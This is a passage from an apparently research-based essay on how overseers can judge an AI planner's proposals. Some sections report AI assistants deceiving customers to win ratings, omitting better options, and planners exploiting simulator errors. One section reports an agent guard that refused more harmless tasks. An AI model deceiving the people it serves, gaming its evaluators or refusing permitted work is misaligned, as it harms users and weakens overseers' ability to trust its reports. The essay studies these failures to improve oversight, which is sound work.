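Adding a detail to a prediction can never make it more probable. A flood caused by an earthquake is one kind of flood, so it can't be more likely than a flood from any cause. People often judge the more detailed prediction to be more likely, an error called the conjunction fallacy. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 Canadian students to estimate the chance of an event happening the following year (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983). Half of them were asked about a flood somewhere in North America that would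 drown more than 1,000 people, and they gave an average estimate of 2.2%. The other half were asked about an earthquake in California causing such a flood, and their average was 3.1%.

Professional forecasters, many of whom used scenarios in their work, made the same mistake. At a congress in Istanbul, one group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations at 0.14%. Another group put the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a break at 0.47%.

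A detail seems to have this effect mainly when it helps to explain the outcome. In another problem, 58% of students thought that a man chosen at random was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the man over 55 was unrelated to the man who had the heart attack, the figure fell to 29%. A story about the flood plan would be full of such explanations: the wetlands disappear, silt travels downstream, the riverbed rises and the town floods. Each step makes the story more convincing, although the whole sequence is less probable than a flood in the town from any cause.

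But the experiment with the students shows only that the two groups can't both have been right. Students who hadn't thought of earthquakes may have put the chance of a flood too low, in which case the detailed version reminded the others of a real danger. A story about silt could help the official in the same way. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show an outcome is feasible, but thought them highly misleading as the main way to estimate probabilities.

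They also gave a reason why scenarios tend to favour approval. A plan succeeds through a sequence of likely steps, which makes a good story, but it can fail in many different ways that are each unlikely. If each of the flood plan's twelve steps independently has a 95% chance of going well, the chance that all of them do is only 54%. People who read a report describing twelve likely successes in order may not realise the chance is that low.

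Asking the question differently makes the fallacy less common. When students had to estimate percentages for the heart-attack problem, 65% of them committed it. The rate fell to 31% among students who first estimated how many of the men were over 55, and to 25% among students who estimated how many of 100 men fitted each description. Psychologists disagree about why counting helps, partly because the word "probable" has several everyday meanings. The official could still be asked how many of 100 rivers altered in this way would flood a town downstream, and how many would do so because of silt.

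Imagining an event can also change how likely it seems. In 1985 Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues told students about an illness supposedly spreading on campus. Students who imagined having symptoms that were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, came to think they were more likely to catch it. Students who tried to imagine an inflamed liver and a malfunctioning nervous system came to think it less likely.

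A common explanation is that people treat how easily something comes to mind as evidence. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, examined this idea across 142 papers in which people listed a few or many examples of something before making a judgement. If this explanation is right, asking the official to imagine what could go wrong might make the real danger seem less likely, because silt settling on a riverbed for fifteen years is harder to picture than a bursting embankment.

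### Listing what could go wrong

A written account doesn't need a plot to change a probability. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different answers. People think a death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" is likelier than a death from "natural causes", though these are the same thing. The theory represents a judgement between a hypothesis H and its alternative A as

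P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

where s, the support, is the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind. Dividing a description into its parts usually increases its support, because people remember possibilities they had overlooked or pay more attention to them.

Suppose the official has to say how likely the flood plan is to cause serious harm within fifty years. The words "serious harm" bring to mind evidence with a support of 2, and "no serious harm" has a support of 8, so the answer is 2/(2 + 8) = 20%. A critic of the plan then replaces "serious harm" with a list:

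- a burst embankment (1.5)
- a contractor who opens the gates too late (1.5)
- regular floods in the town (1)
- anything else (1)

Support for "serious harm" is now 5, and the answer rises to 5/(5 + 8) = 38%. The planner could reply by splitting "no serious harm" into three outcomes: the plan works as designed, it works less well than hoped but hurts nobody, or the region abandons it in time. If that raises the support for "no serious harm" to 12, while "serious harm" is still a single phrase with a support of 2, the answer falls to 2/(2 + 12) = 14%.

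The same lists would affect judgements of the harmless version of the plan, which also has embankments and gates. Suppose support for "serious harm" is 1.5 for this version, and the critic's list raises it to 4.

| How the question is worded | Flood plan | Harmless version |
|---|---|---|
| One phrase for each outcome | 20% | 16% |
| A list of possible harms | 38% | 33% |
| A list of ways to avoid harm | 14% | 11% |

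An official who rejects any plan with more than a 25% chance of serious harm would approve both versions in the first row and reject both in the second. The list makes the official's judgement more accurate for the flood plan, which will do harm, and less accurate for the harmless version. It would help the official tell the two apart only if one of its items led to a check that gave different results for each, such as adding up the twelve rises in water level.

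### How much stories and pictures persuade

Vivid information is concrete, emotionally interesting and easy to picture. Blondé and Girandola (2016), in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, pooled 43 experiments with 7,575 participants and found that vivid messages changed attitudes more than plain ones by d = 0.31, and intentions by d = 0.39. These are small to medium effects, and results varied between experiments. In one, people who heard a concrete version of an editorial accepted its argument less than those who heard an abstract version, perhaps because the details distracted them. In two others, vividness made people rate a message as more persuasive without changing their own attitudes.

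The disagreement between experiments turns out to be typical. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, analysed 30 meta-analyses covering 1,149 studies. They expressed each effect as a correlation, r, where 0.15 corresponds to a d of about 0.3, and calculated the range in which 95% of new studies of the same kind should fall. Some of their results were:

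| Comparison | Average advantage (r) | Expected range in new studies |
|---|---|---|
| Vivid instead of plain | 0.15 | −0.17 to 0.44 |
| Story instead of no story | 0.07 | −0.11 to 0.24 |
| Text with pictures instead of text alone | 0.06 | −0.24 to 0.34 |
| Identifiable instead of unidentified victim | 0.05 | −0.17 to 0.27 |
| Statistics instead of a story as evidence | 0.04 | −0.31 to 0.39 |
| More evidence instead of less | 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.40 |

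A negative number means that the comparison came out the other way, which could easily happen in a new study of any row except the last. The writer of the shopkeeper's story therefore can't count on it to persuade the official. But the results differed by medium in *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, the meta-analysis behind the figure for stories. Audio and video stories had a significant effect, and printed ones did not.

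Stories also seem to influence people more than statistics do when people feel strongly about the subject. Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, found across 61 papers that anecdotes influenced people more than statistics did when emotional engagement was high, for example because of a severe threat, and less when it was low. Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, found that stories about the environment raised people's sense of risk and their intention to act, and that video strengthened the effect on perceived risk.

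According to *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015), statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more than stories did, while stories influenced intentions more. Approving a plan is closer to an intention than to a belief, so a story might change the official's decision more than it changes their estimate of the damage.

Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2023), in *Stories, statistics, and memory*, found that people later recall stories more easily than statistics, which can bias their beliefs even if they paid attention to both. If the official reads the report in March and votes in May, he or she may still remember the shopkeeper after forgetting the table of losses. It isn't clear how far this applies to trained decision-makers, since *Stories vs Statistics* (2018) notes that much of the earlier research tested people without professional experience on unfamiliar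 tasks.

These effect sizes measure how far people moved towards a message, not whether their judgement became more accurate. Movement towards the message counts as success whether the experiment tests a message against smoking or an advertisement for a soft drink.

### What makes AI persuasive

Recent experiments with AI suggest that an overseer should worry more about long lists of facts than about moving stories. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 written conversations, most of them about British policy, with 6,923 people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. AI systems moved people's agreement with a policy 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared.

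Human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. The AI's advantage apparently came from how much it wrote. It averaged 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed, it made about 12 such claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

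Across the 13 groups compared, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. These are correlations. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). A planner that learned from officials' approval might therefore learn that making many claims works better than showing a film, and that the accuracy of those claims matters little. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also reports that, in earlier large experiments, factual richness mattered more than tailoring messages to the reader or using a larger model.

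In an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser. The AI's instructions were to give concrete facts about what a donation would achieve. It raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with an unrelated conversation, while the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. So a factual account of consequences can change what people do, but the experiment included no bad charity for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the account made their judgement more accurate.

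The same problem affects a more hopeful experiment. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people talked to an AI about conspiracy theories, and their belief fell by 11.6 points when the AI supplied facts and counterarguments without being told to persuade them. Warning people that it would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect, but removing its facts and arguments weakened it sharply. These results seem to show good evidence persuading people, but they measure only H, because moving people away from conspiracy theories resembles rejecting bad plans. Hackenburg and colleagues cite other research in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs.

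Outside such experiments, AI persuasion has been much weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks it had moved their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI is highly persuasive in studies but that there is no evidence of this outside them.

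The most likely explanation is that people seldom sit through an argument they didn't ask for. Officials review plans as part of their job, so they are more like the participants in the single conversation. Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The fading would come too late if an official had approved the plan on the day, but it is a reason to ask officials again after a delay, before any work begins.

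### A two-minute film about dementia

The closest thing to a test of whether a vivid preview improves a decision comes from medicine. Volandes, Paasche-Orlow and colleagues asked 200 people aged 65 or over what care they would want if they developed advanced dementia (*Video decision support tool for advance care planning in dementia*, 2009). Everyone heard a description of the condition, and a randomly chosen group then watched a two-minute film of a patient who couldn't respond to her family, walk or feed herself.

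Participants could choose care that prolongs life by every available means, limited care such as antibiotics and hospital admission, or comfort care that only relieves symptoms.

| Choice | Description only (106 people) | Description and film (94 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort care | 64% | 86% |
| Limited care | 19% | 9% |
| Life-prolonging care | 14% | 4% |
| Uncertain | 3% | 1% |

Volandes and colleagues give two reasons to think that the film improved these decisions. People who saw it scored 4.5 out of 5 on a quiz about advanced dementia, compared with 3.8 for those who only heard the description. Among those the researchers could reach six weeks later, 6% of the film group had changed their choice, compared with 29% of the other group. The difference remains after allowing for chance agreement between people's first and later choices.

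Both reasons are weaker than they look. The film's soundtrack repeated the description, so people who watched it heard the facts twice, and three of the five quiz questions were about things the film showed. Their choices could have been stable because the film helped them discover what they wanted, or because it made a lasting impression on them. The lead researcher also shot and edited the film, carried out some of the interviews and made all the follow-up calls, knowing who had seen it.

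Still, the result is worth taking seriously. Nearly three in ten people who had only heard a description gave a different answer six weeks later, which suggests that many of them had no firm preference to begin with. A fuller test could record people's values beforehand, such as how much they mind depending on others, and check whether the film makes their choices fit those values better. If the film improves judgement, people who care most about living as long as possible should be no less likely to choose life-prolonging care after watching it.

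Later trials found similar changes. *Association of Communication Interventions to Discuss Code Status With Patient Decisions* describes one by El-Jawahri and colleagues (2016) with 246 hospital patients who had advanced heart failure. Of those who saw a six-minute film and received a checklist, 68% chose to forgo resuscitation, compared with 35% of those who received only a spoken description. The film group also had higher knowledge scores (4.1 compared with 3.0).

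A trial by Hanson and colleagues (2017), summarised in *Enhancing shared and surrogate decision making for people living with dementia*, followed 302 nursing home residents with advanced dementia and the relatives who made decisions for them. Half of the relatives watched an 18-minute film and had a structured meeting with staff. After three months, they were no more likely than the others to agree with staff about the goals of care. By nine months, or the resident's death, 88% of them thought that they agreed with staff, compared with 71% of the others. Agreement is valuable in a nursing home, but it doesn't show that a judgement is accurate, since the official and the planner could agree on a plan that would flood the town.

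### The dispute over patients' stories

Video is now the most common technology in digital decision aids for late dementia care, according to *Digital Decision Aids to Support Decision-Making in Palliative and End-of-Life Dementia Care*. Personal stories are more controversial. Supporters think they help patients imagine a life they have not experienced. Critics say one patient's experience can draw attention away from the figures on how often a treatment works. Volandes and colleagues acknowledged this dispute, and acknowledged that anyone can make a video that favours a particular view.

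Researchers and clinicians developed the International Patient Decision Aid Standards to judge the quality of decision aids for patients. Under the original 2005 checklist, patients' stories should represent a range of positive and negative experiences, and the aid should report any financial or other reason the patients had for telling them. A 2013 review for the standards found too little evidence to conclude that adding personal stories helps people make informed decisions.

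With a range of experiences, the official would hear from at least one person in the town, but that wouldn't settle how many townspeople to include. One story from the region and one from the town would suggest that the plan harms as many people as it helps. Choosing people at random would be more representative, but only 9,000 of the 2,009,000 people affected live in the town, so ten random stories would have about a 4% chance of including any of them. Stories can show what a consequence is like for the person who suffers it, but the official would need another source for the number of people affected and the size of the loss.

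### Asking someone who has been there

People who imagine a future event are also trying to predict how it would feel. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues tested an alternative to imagining the event in *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009). In their first experiment, women predicted how much they would enjoy a speed date with a particular man. Some saw his photograph and read his profile. Others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. The second group predicted more accurately.

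In another experiment, people predicted how they would feel after a peer evaluated them. Those who knew how someone else had felt after being evaluated predicted more accurately than those who read the evaluation in advance. Participants still believed that the profile or the evaluation would be more useful than knowing how someone else had felt.

This is a test of accuracy, because the researchers compared each prediction with what the person later felt. The result also favours the less vivid information, since another person's rating doesn't describe what the experience looks like. For the flood plan, the official might learn more by asking people in a town that floods every few years how they rate their lives than by watching a film of flooded streets.

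The advice works only if the other person has had much the same experience, as when Gilbert's participants consulted people from their own social circle about the same date or a similar evaluation. It can't help with a plan that no one has tried. Other people's experience also answers only part of the official's question. The residents of a flooded town know what flooding is like, but not whether silt will cause a flood in another town in year 15.

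### Scenarios written by AI

Language models can now write any number of such accounts, which researchers have begun using to judge policies and products. In *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024), Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos had GPT-4 write short stories about harms from AI in the media, then rewrite them as if the European Union's transparency rules were in force. They asked 234 people to rate the stories for severity, plausibility and other qualities. The ratings suggested that the rules would reduce harms to work and well-being but do little about harms to social cohesion or security.

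The method is useful for finding out which harms worry people. It has a weakness as a forecast, because the model's rewrite of each story determined how well the rules worked.

*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to measuring detection. It describes a tool that uses a language model to suggest who might use a new AI application and how it could hurt them. In a study with 42 people who build such applications, those who had used the tool became better at identifying possible harms on their own. This is the skill the official needs most, since nothing in the planner's report suggests looking beyond the border. But the critic's list in the worked example also named more possible harms, and it made both versions of the plan look dangerous.

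### An experiment that would measure detection

To test whether vivid accounts help, researchers would need plans with known results, either old plans or plans from a simulation with fixed rules. The plans should come in matched pairs, one good and one bad, like the flood plan and its harmless version. Each plan needs a plain account and a vivid one containing the same facts. Otherwise people who saw the vivid account might do better only because they had more information.

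The good plans need accounts as vivid as those of the bad ones. Otherwise, participants could score well by rejecting every plan that came with a vivid account. For the harmless version, the shopkeeper might watch from the window on the worst night of the winter as the river stops just below the top of the wall. A separate group should rate all the accounts for vividness beforehand, without knowing which plans are bad.

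Participants would then approve or reject the plans, and the researchers would compare d′ and c for the two kinds of account. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, people with plain accounts reject 50% of bad plans and 10% of good ones, and that people with vivid accounts reject 70% of bad plans and still 10% of good ones. If each person judges one plan, the researchers would need about 260 people for each combination of plan (good or bad) and account (plain or vivid), or a little over 1,000 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement in d′.

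Neutral writers would write those accounts, whereas a planner would write its own. The researchers could add a third set by having a language model write a hundred true accounts of each plan and keeping the one that wins the most approval in a trial run. If d′ rose with the neutral accounts and fell with the selected ones, overseers would have good reason to have someone other than the planner write the accounts.

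## Can simulated outcomes be trusted?

Researchers have used simulations, the other kind of preview, both to show people how something turned out before they rate it and to predict an action's effects before anyone carries it out. The results are good when the question is narrow and nobody has searched for plans that exploit the simulator's mistakes. A planner for a whole region might meet neither condition.

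### Rating advice after the result is known

Companies often train AI assistants on ratings that people give at the end of a conversation, before they know whether the advice was any good. An assistant can then earn high ratings by raising false hopes. Kaiqu Liang and colleagues proposed an alternative in *RLHS*, short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation:

1. The assistant advises a customer, for example about which of three televisions to buy.
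2. The customer buys one of them or buys nothing.
3. A world model simulates the outcome, such as whether the television has the features the customer needs.
4. The customer, or an AI model playing the customer, rates the assistant after seeing this outcome.
5. Training makes highly rated kinds of advice more likely.

Ratings given before the outcome are foresight feedback, and ratings given after it are hindsight feedback. To define the difference, let U(s, d) be how much the customer benefits from decision d if the facts are s. After the conversation the customer has a state of mind z and gives each possible set of facts a probability b(s | z). The world model has its own information w and gives the same facts a probability P(s | w). In simplified form,

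foresight value = Σ b(s | z) U(s, d)

hindsight value = Σ P(s | w) U(s, d)

where Σ means adding up over all the possible facts. The assistant's words affect z, so it can raise the foresight value by making the customer too optimistic. They don't affect w, provided that the world model never sees the conversation.

Suppose a television has a 30% chance of having the screen a customer needs. Buying it is worth 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing is worth 0. If an assistant honestly says the chance is 30%, the customer buys nothing, so the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. If it says 90%, the customer buys the television and expects a value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so training on foresight rewards the lie. The average hindsight value of buying is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so training on hindsight discourages the lie. Counterfactual oracles also keep persuasion from earning rewards,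 because the answers that earn rewards are hidden.

Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight training works even if the simulation is somewhat inaccurate, because its errors don't depend on what the assistant said. They tested the method on a small assistant and scored it by "true utility", which was −1 if the customer bought something unsuitable and 0 if the customer bought nothing. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. After training on immediate ratings, the assistant averaged −0.71. After hindsight training, it averaged 0.18 when a model ten times larger simulated the outcomes and 0.12 when the assistant's own model did.

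### Two hundred shoppers

The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two assistants, one trained on foresight feedback and the other on hindsight feedback. Each participant had a requirement, such as a very high-resolution screen, and could ask about that feature and the price before deciding whether to buy. They rated the assistant from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

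| | Trained on foresight | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows why it is risky to approve plans based on a report. Right after the conversation, people were as pleased with the assistant that misled them as with the one that helped them. Their early ratings of the misleading assistant did not correlate significantly with true utility.

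The study is good evidence that hindsight training improves shopping advice. It doesn't show that people judge well from simulations, because participants saw the true result, not a simulated one. The result was also easy to check, such as whether a television had the screen. An AI model gave the ratings in training. Its preferences matched those of most human participants in all ten scenarios the researchers checked, but these were also shopping decisions.

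One failure is especially relevant to the flood plan. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at $950 and $770. The assistant trained on hindsight said that only the $950 model met the requirement, and the customer bought it. During training, the simulated outcome covered only the product the customer bought, so it could reveal a lie about that product but not a better product that the assistant didn't mention.

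### Plans that exploit the simulator

Hiding the conversation from the simulator also protects less than it seems to. In the television example, suppose the world model wrongly puts the chance of a suitable screen at 60%. The hindsight value of buying is then 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is better than buying nothing, so training rewards the lie again. Although the assistant can't raise the simulator's estimates, it can steer customers towards products that the simulator already overrates.

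A planner has more room to do this. The simulator can ignore the planner's description of the flood plan, but it has to simulate the plan itself. A planner that tries many plans will tend to pick one the simulator overrates. Its search can find ways to fool the simulator, as with the camera in the vault, and the best-looking of a thousand plans owes part of its score to error.

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured how often this happens. In one task, a planner had to find a way through a door between two rooms. In each round it tried 300 sequences of actions, used a learned world model to predict where each would lead, and based the next round on the best 30. After every round, the researchers ran the current plan in a separate simulator that stood in for reality. The share of plans that reached the goal fell from 56% after 11 rounds to 39% after 30 and 28%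 after 60, although the world model predicted better and better results throughout. The search was exploiting errors in the training data, where the recorded positions didn't match the images.

Longer searches don't always do this much damage. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on 8% or fewer.

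They also tried to recognise the failing plans from the world model's predictions. Given one failing and one successful plan, they could pick out the failing one from the predicted result 51% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. No other score they tried exceeded 63%. If the scores follow bell curves, these figures correspond to a d′ of about 0.04 and 0.47. For nearly all the failing plans, the predicted ending resembled the training images as closely as a real image would. A person watching a film of these predictions would probably have seen a convincing success.

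*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) explains why the problem is hard to avoid. Let J(π) be the true value of a plan π and Ĵ(π) its value in the simulator. The simulator is exploitable if there are two plans for which

J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

The simulator therefore ranks the worse plan higher. The paper proves that such a pair exists whenever plans can vary continuously, unless the simulator ranks all plans correctly or gives them all the same value. A short list of plans can also contain a misranked pair. These results don't show that a planner will find such a pair or that the mistake will be large. The paper also derives how far ahead a planner can safely look if small mistakes are acceptable.

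High average accuracy therefore gives little assurance that a simulator's outcomes can be trusted. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) points out that a simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still make an error at one crucial step that a search learns to exploit. It proposes training the simulator against an opponent that looks for the plans the simulator gets most wrong.

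Tian and colleagues repaired their planner another way, by training a small network to estimate which movement would lead from one predicted state to the next. A plan lost points if its movement didn't match the estimate. Success after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 76%. A similar check on the flood plan might estimate what building work would produce the predicted water levels and compare it with the work proposed. That could expose an impossible forecast, but a check based on records that leave out silt would miss the same danger as the forecast.

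Someone watching a simulated video of a plan's outcome has to judge both whether the plan succeeds in the video and whether the video is faithful to what would really happen. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to evaluate robots, makes the same distinction for generated videos of robots, which can show a robot completing a task it would fail in reality. An official watching a video of a dry town in year 20 could easily see whether the plan had worked in the video, but could hardly tell by looking whether the video was accurate.

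### Predicting what an agent is about to do

Some systems use predictions to stop AI agents before they do damage. In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that upgrades a computer's main copy of the Python programming language to get one project running, but breaks other software that depends on the old version. Their system uses a language model to predict the immediate and later effects of each proposed action and compare them with written safety rules. If the predicted risk is too high, the agent has to reconsider.

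On OS-Harm, a set of tests for agents that operate computers, the share of tasks in which the agent followed the rules rose from 87.0% to 99.0%. On WASP, where attackers hide instructions in web pages, it rose from 54.8% to 97.6%. A language model judged whether the agent had followed the rules. The agent also completed more tasks.

Most of the improvement was on tasks with immediate dangers. On tasks with delayed risks, such as storing a password where others could read it, the agent already followed the rules 93.2% of the time without help, and SafePred raised this to 100%. Judging by the percentages, there were probably 44 such tasks, so the improvement came from about three of them. With a general safety reminder instead, the agent also followed the rules 100% of the time but completed only 2.3% of the tasks.

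In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested SafePred against their own system. DreamGuard summarises everything an agent has done so far as a set of numbers, predicts how the next action would change them, and estimates the risk from the result. It took about 25 milliseconds per action, while SafePred took at least seven seconds. The table shows how often each system intervened in unsafe runs (H) and safe runs (F), and the d′ calculated from these rates.

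| Benchmark | DreamGuard: H | F | d′ | SafePred: H | F | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 3.6 | 37.0% | 44.4% | −0.2 |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 1.3 | 33.5% | 5.1% | 1.2 |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 1.7 | 37.5% | 1.2% | 1.9 |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 2.0 | 14.7% | 30.8% | −0.5 |

SafetyDrift is the benchmark most like the flood plan, because its risks build up over several steps. SafePred did slightly worse than chance on it. DreamGuard did extremely well, usually intervening several steps before the first harmful action. But it had trained on other runs from the same benchmark, and judging by the percentages, the test probably had only 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs. On AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, the two systems were about equally good at telling unsafe runs from safe ones, and DreamGuard caught more of the unsafe runs mainly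 because it intervened more readily.

A further test shows more directly that prediction helps. Lin and colleagues tested DreamGuard on ASSE-Security without the part that predicts the situation after the action, so that it judged only the current situation. It still caught 76.1% of unsafe runs, but its false alarms rose from 9.8% to 25.4%, and d′ fell from 2.0 to 1.4.

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SeerGuard*, built a similar system for agents that operate mobile phones. It rejects openly harmful requests, then describes in words what the screen will probably show after each tap and decides whether that is safe. They tested it on 150 dangerous and 100 harmless tasks and published combined scores for safety and usefulness. Working back from those scores gives the following results for an agent based on the language model GPT-5.1:

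| | Agent alone | With SeerGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous tasks refused | 49% | 69% |
| Dangerous tasks completed | 37% | 13% |
| Harmless tasks refused | 1% | 22% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 92% | 65% |

The agent did much less harm, which could well justify the lost work. But if each refusal counts as a judgement that the task is dangerous, d′, which measures how well the agent tells dangerous tasks from harmless ones, fell from about 2.3 to 1.3. The first figure is imprecise because the 1% is a single task, but the agent mostly became more cautious, with no sign that it got better at making this distinction.

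SeerGuard also predicts only one tap ahead. On yes-or-no questions about the next screen, its model was right 76.2% of the time, compared with 83.2% for people. Forecasting a riverbed fifteen years ahead is a very different problem, although it can draw on physical laws.

In all three systems, a machine rather than a person judges the prediction. SafePred and SeerGuard write their predictions in ordinary language, so an overseer could read them, but these experiments didn't test whether reading them would help. DreamGuard's prediction is a list of numbers that an overseer couldn't interpret.

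### Watching a robot's next movement

In *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays* (2017), Rosen, Whitney and colleagues asked 32 people to judge whether a robot arm would hit blocks on a table. Each person judged the same 14 movements in three ways. First they watched the arm move and pressed a stop button if they expected a collision. Then they judged previews of the planned movements on a computer screen and in a headset, in an order that varied between participants. The headset drew the arm's future positions over the real table.

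| | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| No preview | 60% | 0.82 |
| Preview on a screen | 66% | 0.94 |
| Preview in a headset | 76% | 1.79 |

The headset roughly doubled d′, a measure of how well people tell safe movements from unsafe ones. People also answered 62% faster with the headset than with the screen. The screen's advantage over no preview could have been due to chance. Everyone began without a preview, so practice may explain part of the headset's advantage over no preview, but it can't easily explain the headset's advantage over the screen.

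The headset showed the real blocks, while the screen showed a reconstruction of them from a single depth camera. The most helpful preview therefore simulated the least, adding only the arm's path, which the robot's software had already fixed. Also, nobody had searched for paths that would look safe in a headset. With the flood plan, by contrast, the plan is clear but the simulation has to supply everything else.

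Engineers find such previews useful in practice. *ROS2MR* (2026), which describes a newer tool for displaying robot movements, still cites the 32-person experiment. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a robotics competition in which a fall would have meant defeat. Previewing the robot's next movements before it climbed out of a car made the operators more confident.

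A preview can also hide parts of the scene that people need to see. In a six-person pilot study for *ReachVox* (2025), a cloud of transparent robot arms helped participants see how much space the robot would need but covered important parts of the scene. The researchers left this preview out of their main study.

### Simulated people and their reactions

The flood plan's results also depend on what people do. The contractor may open the gates late, and families may build houses on land that the embankments now protect. Researchers increasingly use language models to simulate such behaviour.

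A simulated population can give realistic answers and still react wrongly to a change. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used an experiment that had tested 11 ways of influencing people's views on climate change and their willingness to act, with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. They gave three small, older language models a profile of each participant and had them predict that person's answers.

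On a 100-point scale, the language models' predictions missed people's answers by 24 to 26 points on average. Simple statistical models trained on real answers did about as well, missing by 23 to 24 points. But when predicting how much each method changed people's answers, the language models missed by about 9 points, compared with 4 for the statistical models. The official needs this second kind of prediction, because the effect of a plan is the difference between what happens with it and without it.

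Making the answers more realistic didn't solve the problem. Li and Ji gave the models examples of how similar people had answered, which brought the predicted answers closer to the real ones, but one model's error in predicting effects on behaviour rose from 8.4 points to 44.2. The models also seemed to overstate how closely people's actions follow their beliefs. The correlation between belief and action was 0.11 among the real participants, but 0.39 among those simulated by one of the models.

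*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) reports a separate survey experiment in which language models reproduced the direction of several effects but did not consistently reproduce their size.

These studies used general-purpose models, and specialised training seems to help a great deal. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model called Chiron on records of human behaviour. Their data covered 288,307 person records and 78 social science experiments. In their simulations, Chiron's errors in estimating the size of experimental effects were 82% to 94% lower. Simulated people now look much more promising than they did a few months earlier. But reactions to a survey or a message are easier to check than reactions to a public works programme that lasts for decades. None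 of these results compares a forecast with what happened after a government carried out a plan.

### A map that ends at the border

Suppose the planner had a perfect simulator of its own region, one that correctly predicted every water level, including the effects of silt, and every choice that residents make. If the simulator's map ended at the regional border, it would still predict nothing about the town outside. An official could compare its forecasts with measurements from inside the region for fifty years and never find an error.

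Now suppose the harmless version of the plan would save the region $30 million a year instead of $40 million. Over fifty years, the totals would be:

| | Flood plan | Harmless version |
|---|---|---|
| Region only | $2,000 million | $1,500 million |
| Region and town | $20 million | $1,500 million |

The regional simulation is accurate but puts the plans in the wrong order because it leaves out the town. A larger simulation that included the town but wrongly showed it dry would produce the same first row. The two mistakes are closely related, since *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that a correct simulator with a badly chosen score can reproduce any misranking of two plans that a faulty simulator causes. Better data about the river could correct the larger simulation, but more data about the region wouldn't add the missing town to the regional one.

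Hindsight feedback wouldn't help if it used the same map, just as it didn't stop the shopping assistant from leaving out the cheaper dishwasher.

A simulation's end date also matters. Liang and colleagues show that hindsight ratings approach the ideal as the simulated period gets longer. How quickly this happens depends on how much weight later years receive. If each year counts 5% less than the one before, a simulation that stops after year 14 leaves out all the harm to the town and 49% of the total weight. Stopping after year 50 would leave out 8% of the weight.

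The planner shouldn't be the one to choose these limits. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a task can succeed technically and still place unfair burdens on people who didn't ask for it, and argues that those people need notice and a way to object. For the flood plan, this could mean letting every community along the river see the map and ask for changes before the planner runs the simulation.

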